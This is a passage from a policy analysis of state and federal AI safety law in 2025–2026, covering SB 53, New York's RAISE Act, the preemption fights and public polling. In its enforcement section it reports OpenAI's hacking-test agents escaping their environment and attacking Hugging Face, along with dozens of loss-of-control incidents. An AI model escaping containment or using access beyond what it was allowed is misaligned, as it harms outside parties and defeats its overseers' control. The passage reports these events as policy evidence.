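The sharpest dispute was over subpoenas OpenAI used to demand documents from several nonprofits that had criticised it. It issued them while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who objected to its plan to become a more conventional company. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with a subpoena for material including his private messages with legislators about SB 53. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics and denied that Musk funded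 Encode. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief on Musk's side, and that it was normal to ask who was behind the group.

Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about money, but it is less convincing for the requests for messages about a state bill that was not at issue in Musk's lawsuit, although lawyers often ask for more than they need. The subpoenas did not stop the bill, but answering one costs a small nonprofit far more than sending it costs OpenAI, which could deter groups from campaigning for the next bill.

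In New York, Hochul proposed her changes after lobbying by the technology industry (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, thanked her for aligning the law with California's and said this would reduce the "patchwork" of state rules. Trump had signed an order against state AI laws a week earlier, so both companies and state officials had reason to prefer two matching laws.

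### Enforcement in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had also received one of OpenAI's subpoenas, accused the company of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. They disagreed partly about what OpenAI's own safety plan required, a predictable problem when a law enforces documents that companies write themselves. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law's only requirements were to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

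A much more serious case followed in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the state's later complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to the tests.

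Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Wiener called this a mistake. The law's definitions explain much of the gap. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far less than a billion dollars. A prosecutor could argue that the agents had deceived their developer, but would also have to show that this materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The broader list of incidents in RAISE as passed would probably have required a report within 72 hours. RAISE's release ban would not have helped, because the bill did not count testing a model as deploying it.

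California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had escaped in earlier weeks. The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation as well (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that its models got past their controls and says it has since isolated its tests better and added monitoring.

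The choice of statutes suggests that the state's lawyers thought older, general laws gave them a stronger case. The unfair competition law covers "unlawful" practices, so they could still use it to argue that OpenAI broke SB 53. It also lets them seek a court order to stop the conduct, whereas SB 53's own remedy for a broken safety plan is a fine. SB 53 left existing law in place, so a weak disclosure law did not protect OpenAI from this suit.

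Outsiders cannot judge how well companies have complied overall. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, and California's first anonymized summary of them is not due until January 2027. New York is still setting up its oversight. In September 2026, Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the state's AI oversight office (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Attorney General Letitia James created an enforcement unit in November, and developers can now register ahead of the January deadline (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

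### A first step or a settlement?

Bores said New York had proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step". On disclosure, the evidence for this is decent. New York shortened California's deadline and created an office that can demand more information, and Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). SB 53's text also anticipates further legislation if smaller developers' models become dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step too and want California to strengthen independent evaluation, though their project included Cuéllar, who helped write the original expert report and now works at Anthropic.

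The best evidence that disclosure can act as a settlement also comes from New York, where the legislature passed a release ban and Governor Hochul used SB 53 as the template for removing it. This differs somewhat from crowding out, in which an easy measure makes the problem seem dealt with, because Hochul did not need to believe that California had solved anything. SB 53 gave her a finished text that the industry could accept, and it made anything stricter look like a departure from a common standard. She might have gutted or vetoed the bill anyway, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047 when no such template existed, so SB 53 may have affected how she weakened the bill more than whether she did.

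So far, disclosure laws in California and New York have led to more disclosure, but not to a power to stop a release. Hochul said in September that New York could require safeguards such as a kill switch, but the new office's express power to add requirements covers reporting and publication, so a kill switch would probably need another bill.

The Hugging Face attack is the kind of evidence that supporters of disclosure hoped would justify stronger rules, but it became known because the victim noticed it, not through an SB 53 report. Legislators have had little chance to act on it. New York's regular session ended before the attack, and California's ended on 31 August, five days after OpenAI published its account. The 2027 sessions will be a fairer test of whether such evidence leads to stronger rules, particularly in California, where Newsom will no longer be governor.

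## The accelerationist movement and the campaign to override state AI laws

While legislators in California and New York were writing their AI laws, a coalition of investors, technology companies and Trump administration officials was trying to stop states from writing any. A federal law can override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. Some members of the coalition only wanted one set of rules for the whole country. Others were accelerationists, who believe that developers should build AI as fast as possible and that slowing them does more harm than good.

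### The accelerationists' case

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote under the name Beff Jezos, helped start an online movement called effective accelerationism in 2022. Its ideas reached a wider public through Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm later led the campaign against SB 1047. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen argued that technology is the only source of growth that never runs out. He also argued that slowing AI leads to deaths that AI could have prevented, from causes such as pandemics and car crashes, and he called those deaths "a form of murder".

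About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths, which is a serious objection to a pause. But a year's delay would save just as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people by 0.0075 percentage points. So the objection holds only if the risk is tiny or if delay does almost nothing to reduce it.

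Andreessen thought the risk of AI killing people was tiny. In an earlier essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he called it a category error to fear that AI will decide to kill people because, he argued, a machine is not alive and has no goals. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 makes this argument less convincing. The attack did not come close to causing human extinction, but it shows that a program can do serious damage its makers did not intend, whether or not it is alive or has goals.

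Andreessen argued in the same essay that regulation would protect large firms. He compared AI safety campaigners to the Baptists who sincerely wanted Prohibition, and the heads of large AI companies to the bootleggers who profited from it. Vice President J. D. Vance made a similar point at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, saying that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. The question is fair and fits Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit, but most of the largest developers opposed SB 1047.

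Both men also warned about China. Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it, and Vance told European governments that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. Concern about China is a strong argument against a long American pause that Chinese developers would not join, but a weak one against a disclosure law, which takes little time to comply with. Chinese developers also face regulation. Since 2023 they have had to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public, though those rules are mostly about political content.

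### Ball on the dangers of a central regulator

Dean Ball makes a more careful case in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He accepts that frontier developers pose unusual risks and that society should build safeguards at the frontier, but he objects to giving that job to a single government agency.

Such an agency would know less about the technology than the companies it regulated, so its staff would tend to defer to them even if nobody was corrupt. Ball worries at least as much about pressure from groups outside the AI industry. AI threatens the incomes of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, and an agency with authority over all frontier models would give them a single place to lobby. For example, they could demand that a licensed professional check any AI output that competes with their work. Ball also doubts that Congress would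 pay for a competent regulator. The bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has had support from both parties but still lacks the money to do its job.

The point about professions is persuasive about an agency with broad powers, but much less so about one that deals only with catastrophes. A bar association would struggle to use a law about biological weapons to stop a chatbot from drafting wills. Professions can also lobby legislatures directly, and Ball concedes that these problems will probably arise under any approach.

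Ball's alternative is for government to license competing private bodies to oversee developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The private bodies might compete by being lenient, though Ball proposes safeguards against this. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, finds the same weakness in Illinois's new audit law, under which each developer pays its own auditor. Bullock, who studies AI law and wants stronger safety rules, thinks only federal rule-making could keep such auditors honest.

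### Is Anthropic's advocacy regulatory capture?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying on X to an essay by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who had written that he was afraid of what AI was becoming. Sacks blamed the company for a wave of state bills that he said was hurting startups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later that startups were among its most important customers, that SB 53 exempted smaller companies, and that Anthropic would have preferred a national standard.

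The claim about startups doesn't fit the evidence well. A company that wanted to keep out newcomers would be unlikely to support a law that exempts them from most of its requirements. SB 53 also puts little burden on Anthropic's large rivals. Bullock notes that xAI complies by publishing a bare outline of its safety practices. Even Ball, who doesn't want a central regulator, observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

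However, Anthropic has clearly influenced state laws. It won major concessions on SB 1047, and SB 53 resembles its own practices.

Earlier research helps clarify which of these activities should count as capture. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen of the interviews covered agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials pay attention to, and 13 covered direct advocacy. The experts worried mainly that capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. By that standard, Anthropic's part in weakening SB 1047 looks more like capture than its support for SB 53 does, and a campaign to cancel state laws without replacing them looks more like capture than either. However, the interviews recorded experts' beliefs and did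 not measure how much any company had changed a law.

### From Biden's order to a 99–1 vote

The Trump administration first targeted a disclosure rule. In October 2023 President Biden had ordered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. The order did not let the government block a model's release. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need Congress's approval, because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders.

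State laws were harder to remove. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year freeze on enforcing most state AI laws to Trump's budget bill. They chose that bill because it could pass the Senate by a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes and therefore some support from the other party. The freeze would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing", in Bullock's words. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported it, as did large technology companies and Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic opposed it.

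The House passed the budget bill by one vote. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas turned the freeze into a condition on federal broadband money so that it would satisfy the rules for budget bills. But 17 Republican governors, 40 attorneys general from both parties and many child-safety groups objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitation, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

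The opposition was smaller than that margin suggests. Once the deal collapsed, the freeze was going to lose anyway, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The defeat is also weak evidence of how senators viewed frontier AI rules, since the objections were mostly about children, consumers and musicians. Frontier safety bills survived partly because the freeze would also have blocked much more popular laws.

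### The executive order and the letter to Utah

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republican leaders were again circulating language to override state AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but left it out in December after objections from both parties.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. He also asked for a proposal that Congress could pass, because a president can't repeal a state law by order. The order singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado has since replaced that law with a milder one, though businesses in the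 state had been fighting the original long before the order.

Pressure worked better on a Republican legislature. In Utah, Republican representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in a letter, and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a state senator. One local race is weak evidence of what voters think of AI, but defying the White House evidently did not end his career.

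### The 2026 drafts

The White House published a framework for federal legislation in March 2026, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Blackburn offered a competing version with strict protections for children. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and Bullock dates the administration's change of attitude to this announcement. By early June, Trump had ordered a voluntary programme to test the cyber capabilities of frontier models before release. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. This restriction was harsher than anything in SB 53, even though the administration had spent a year opposing disclosure laws.

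Mythos also led Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, to work with Obernolte, who had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. On 4 June they and two more members from each party published a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). They wrote that the draft would "establish one national standard", according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

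The draft would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It exempted laws of general application and laws about what happens after a model is deployed. Unless Congress renewed them, the override and the section requiring outside audits would both have expired after three years, so the states would have regained their powers when the federal audits ended.

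It is unclear which of these clauses would have covered a state ban on dangerous releases, like the one New York's legislature passed in 2025. The exemption covers laws about "deployment", but the draft's definition of "development" includes deciding before deployment whether a model is safe enough. Trahan's office said the draft would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, along with a few other California laws. Bullock thinks courts would apply the draft to more laws than these. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state rule on chatbots if developers could comply only by changing how they trained their models.

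In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft counted "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack that SB 53 missed. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed US safety institute, but Congress would have had to provide the money in a later spending bill.

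Industry, labour and civil society groups all objected to the bipartisan draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Safety groups objected to its effect on state laws. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a ceiling, and his group had already run advertisements in Trahan's home state against an override, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework proposed so far, but worse than nothing as written. He was less concerned that it would override existing state laws than that it would block stronger ones that states might pass between 2027 and 2029.

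The sponsors narrowed the override within seven weeks. On 23 July, days after OpenAI's agents had escaped, they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited the escape in the announcement (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and fine developers up to $10 million a day for disobeying. The secretary would have to justify an order at a hearing, and developers could appeal to the courts. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those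 grounds, which would make a repeat of the Fable 5 decision harder.

Bullock changed his mind and called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". His praise appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of favourable comments from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, but several of those quoted had criticised the June draft. One group still asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September.

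*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating a tougher bill. It would override state AI laws, but it would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, senior Republicans were considering its central ideas. But the report relies on aides, a lobbyist and another unnamed person. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should test the models. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked the Speaker to postpone that month's recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards.

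On 19 November, after the midterms, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, proposed dropping the override in their outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would combine safety plans, incident reports and outside checks with emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

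| | Effect on state laws | Federal rules in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Budget bill, 2025** | Ten-year freeze on most AI laws | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| **Executive order, December 2025** | Lawsuits and loss of some funding | None at first; asked Congress for a framework | Signed, but cannot repeal state laws |
| **Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026** | Three-year ban on laws about AI development | Disclosure and audits | Sponsors reworked it |
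| **FRONTIER Act, July 2026** | Ban on new duties concerning catastrophic risk | Disclosure, audits and emergency orders | Referred to committees |
| **Senate draft, September 2026** | Override of unknown scope | Duty of care and power to block releases | No text by mid-September |
| **SAFE AI Act, November 2026** | States may go further | Disclosure, outside checks and emergency power | Outline only |

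In about 16 months, the concession needed to pass an override of state AI laws grew from nothing to a government power over AI releases. Mythos and the Hugging Face attack are part of the reason, and so are the Senate's rules. After supporters failed to pass an override through the budget bill, they needed Democratic votes, and Democrats could ask for something in return.

### Did restriction proposals provoke the campaign?

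One argument against proposing restrictions is that they create enemies. On this view, SB 1047 and the calls for a pause provoked the accelerationists, and safety advocates would have met less resistance if they had asked only for disclosure or research money.

Effective accelerationism began in 2022, so it did not start as a reaction to the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. Andreessen's two essays were not a reaction to SB 1047 either, because he published both before Wiener introduced the bill. But the 2023 calls for restriction may have turned a general enthusiasm for technology into opposition to AI safety. Andreessen wrote *Why AI Will Save the World* three months after the pause letter, and much of it is a reply to people who wanted AI rules.

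The override campaign probably had broader causes. When House Republicans proposed the freeze, SB 1047 had failed seven months earlier and no state had a law restricting frontier models. But 38 states together adopted more than 100 other AI laws in the first half of 2025, according to Built In, and a company that has to follow that many laws has good reason to want a single national one. The internet industry won something similar in 1998, without facing any calls for a pause, when Congress stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access.

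Opposition also continued after the bills became milder. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while those close to what companies already did became law. Yet Trump signed his order ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, and the White House attacked Utah's bill even though it was mainly about disclosure. The timing does not rule out that earlier proposals for restrictions provoked opposition to disclosure by making it look like a first step, which is how Bores described SB 53.

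Restriction proposals more plausibly affected how well the opposition organised. Andreessen Horowitz's first big campaign on a state AI bill was against SB 1047. In August 2025 it helped to launch Leading the Future, a political committee that later spent heavily against Bores. The launch came two months after New York's legislature passed his release ban, but also weeks after the Senate rejected the freeze, so the committee's founders could have been reacting to either. Their private messages and fundraising appeals from that summer would be better evidence of their motives than the timing.

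## What polls show about public support for caution

Supporters of AI restrictions have lost several political fights even though most of the public seems to have agreed with them. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, and only 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

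People who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily want a law to slow it down. They may also want to slow development without stopping it, as Americans did in another September poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they were also optimistic about scientific advances.

Other pollsters have worded the question differently. Pew Research Center, in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), also asked about speed, as did The Economist and YouGov in a poll covered in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Annenberg Public Policy Center, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the government was doing enough. Gallup made people choose between rules and speed in a survey described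 in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, from Labow | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026; US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
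| Economist/YouGov, from Tech Newsday | May 2026; Americans | Is AI development moving too fast? | 71% too fast |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026; 1,320 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about enough to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 8% too much |
| Quinnipiac University | March 2026; adults | Is the government doing enough to regulate AI? | 74% no, 13% yes |
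| Gallup, from Vigers and Lall | US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, or develop AI as fast as possible? | 80% keep rules, 9% fastest development |

Anthropic announced Mythos and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the seven months between the Pew and AP-NORC polls, but the two polls can't show whether those events changed anyone's mind. Although their figures are almost identical, 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose an answer. Among Pew's respondents with an opinion, the figure was 75 per cent.

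Gallup's 80 per cent probably overstates support for new restrictions. Respondents chose between maintaining rules and reducing them, which made caution sound like the status quo, although the United States had few federal AI safety rules to maintain. The question also combined AI safety with data security, which people can care about without worrying about advanced AI.

Public unease about AI goes back to at least 2023. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39 per cent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent in 2025 but about the same as the 40 per cent recorded in 2023. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 30 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2026.

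There is less evidence from outside the United States. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026), a news story about an international survey by the polling firm Public First, reports that people were more pessimistic in 2026 than in earlier rounds about how AI would affect them, society and the next generation. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including Britain, Germany and China, about their support for military AI. Neither directly measures how many people abroad want their governments to slow AI down.

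### A ban with 63 per cent support, or 21

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has asked more detailed questions. For AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June and had them choose between pairs of policies. The full wording, which the AI Policy Institute (2026) published separately, offered three policies in all:

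- No regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI.
- Mandatory guardrails against extreme risks, such as AI helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control.
- A temporary ban on building anything more powerful than existing systems, until research proved it safe.

The ban beat no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but lost to guardrails by 66 per cent to 21. Guardrails also beat no regulation, by 78 per cent to 8. Advocates and opponents of a ban could therefore truthfully cite very different levels of voter support, depending on which comparison they used. Support for banning local data centres also depended on the alternative. It was 57 per cent when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, and 38 per cent when the alternative was one with guardrails.

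In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Only 21 per cent chose a similar ban when the alternative was guardrails. One reason for the difference is that people tend to agree with a statement when they are offered no alternative. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) shows one way to reduce this problem. Its measure of support for slowing AI included a statement against slowdown regulation, which the researchers scored in reverse. They measured support for bans separately.

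AIPI recruited its respondents from online panels that anyone can join, which makes its exact percentages less reliable than those of AP-NORC or Pew. Its results by age also conflict with other polls, which is another reason to doubt them. AIPI found that concern about AI rose from 41 per cent among voters under 35 to 73 per cent among those 65 and over, but Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people under 30 in the AP-NORC poll were more concerned than those over 60. Annenberg and Gallup also found young adults more negative. The polls asked different questions, but the differences are probably too small to explain the opposite pattern.

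Even so, margins as large as 78 to 8 are hard to attribute to a poor sample. Most voters seem to want AI development restricted, and to prefer binding conditions to a general halt. California's SB 53 and the final version of New York's RAISE Act are weaker than such conditions because they let companies set the safety standards in their own plans.

### The rival polls on SB 1047

Polls on SB 1047 show how much wording can change the answers. In August 2024, just before the final votes, the California Chamber of Commerce publicised a poll in which more likely voters opposed the bill than supported it. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full questions. Supporters' polls found majorities in favour. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, found 77 per cent support in May, according to The American Prospect, and the AI Policy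 Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59 per cent in July.

After critics complained about its earlier polls, the AI Policy Institute wrote a new one with Dean Ball, who opposed SB1047. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the results.

| | Poll the Chamber publicised | AIPI's July poll | AIPI's poll with Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date and sample** | 9–12 August 2024; 1,005 likely voters | July 2024; Californians | 13–14 September 2024; 1,018 likely voters |
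| **Description of the bill** | "small startup companies to potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines" | Developers must "conduct safety tests" and may be liable for "catastrophic harm" | "safety protocols", "audits" and "a new state board" |
| **Argument against** | Could take "investment and jobs away from California" | Could hit "small AI developers and open source developers hardest" | Could cause "centralization of power within the AI industry" |
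| **Argument for** | None | Future AI could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | Future AI could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| **Support** | 28% | 59% | 62% |
| **Oppose** | 46% | 20% | 25% |

The Chamber's question was misleading about who would pay, because the bill's $100 million threshold exempted nearly all small startups. The question's mention of a new state agency was accurate at the time, since legislators had not yet removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill. A Chamber representative told The American Prospect that the question came from the bill's language on penalties. Wiener called it a "manipulative push poll question", meaning one designed to spread a message instead of measuring opinion.

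AIPI's July question was fairer because it included arguments from both sides, but it was not neutral. It described the bill mainly as safety tests and liability for catastrophes, and few people would oppose precautions against a catastrophe. In AIPI's next poll, reported in *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, support was even higher, at 65 per cent, with 25 per cent opposed.

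The joint poll is the best evidence of the three, because a critic of the bill helped to write it. Support was close to AIPI's earlier figures, so the Chamber's result looks like the outlier. But the poll also suggests that support was weakly held. After reading more of the arguments, 54 per cent sided with supporters and 28 per cent with opponents. When the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side, including Geoffrey Hinton for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the split was 48 to 33. The questions differed, so the decline is only suggestive, but voters in a real campaign would also hear the arguments and the names.

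Californians probably favoured the bill when they heard a fair description of it. But few can have held a firm view if one misleading paragraph was enough to produce a plurality against it. Newsom vetoed the bill two weeks after the joint poll.

### Putting a price on caution

Opponents of AI rules often warn that China will win the AI race, so several pollsters have included that risk in their questions. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from December 2025. About 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The question did not specify whether the United States would fall behind if it developed AI carefully.

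The polling firm Change Research stated the downside of stricter rules more directly when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them. Yet in a March 2025 survey by the same firm, most voters also wanted America to keep its lead.

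Some people become more supportive of rapid AI development when they consider the threat from China. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. The share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 per cent, while 50 per cent still wanted limits. A better experiment would present the China argument to only a randomly chosen half of the sample, because people who answer the same question twice can guess what the pollster is testing.

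It is also unclear how large a loss respondents have in mind. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. But 36 per cent thought China was already more advanced, and only 12 per cent thought the United States was. Someone who believes America is already behind has little reason to reject safety rules for fear of losing the lead. Opinion could shift if more people came to believe that America was ahead.

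None of these polls included a question about whether people would accept slower medical progress, the downside of caution that Andreessen and other accelerationists stress. That argument might be more persuasive than the one about China. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effects in 13 areas, and medical research was the only one where more people expected benefits than harm, by 57 per cent to 16. Asking people to weigh a one-year delay in new cancer drugs against a lower risk of catastrophe could produce a much closer result.

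### The missing polls on safety funding

These polls cover restrictions in detail but include almost nothing on safety funding. The closest comparison is in AIPI's June survey, where 72 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans supported mandatory safety tests before release, while 67 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans supported authorising a federal AI testing office. Support for the office was slightly lower, although the gap is small for a sample of this size. The comparison is also limited because authorising an office is different from funding it.

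The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in battleground areas strongly favoured a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test. The agency would regulate AI as well as monitor it, so supporting it means supporting more than funding.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked whether Congress should spend nearly $32 billion of public money on AI research and development, or first require safety guidelines and outside testing. Most of that money would presumably have gone towards making AI more capable, so the question measures when people would subsidise the industry, not whether they would pay for safety research.

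Little polling supports the claim that safety funding is more popular than restriction. Funding may still pass more easily because no organised group stands to lose from it, but that would reflect lobbying rather than public opinion. Voters might even dislike paying for research that they think AI companies should fund. A fair test would ask a random half of a sample about a safety research budget, stating its cost, and the other half about a rule on AI releases, with a realistic estimate of the delay it would cause.

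### Last of 13 issues

Popular policies can fail when voters care more about other things. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation that Alex Bores launched. Half said AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. That ranking is more credible because Bores's group would have preferred a different result. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 31 per cent of Americans named an economic problem as the country's most important in September 2026.

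AIPI conceded in 2024 that AI was less salient than other political topics. It is hard to tell whether that changed during 2026, because none of these polls ranked AI against the same issues early and late in the year. In AIPI's June survey, 74 per cent expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that is a forecast. Annenberg found no sign that attention grew between late winter and early summer. The share of people who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI went from 78 to 76 per cent. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 per cent, which was within the margin of error.

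Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area did rise in Annenberg's surveys, from 49 to 61 per cent, and strong opposition rose from 31 to 44 per cent. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people both times, so the rise is unlikely to come from a change in the sample. A data centre is a visible local project subject to a planning decision, which makes it easier to campaign on than the risks of a model that nobody has built yet.

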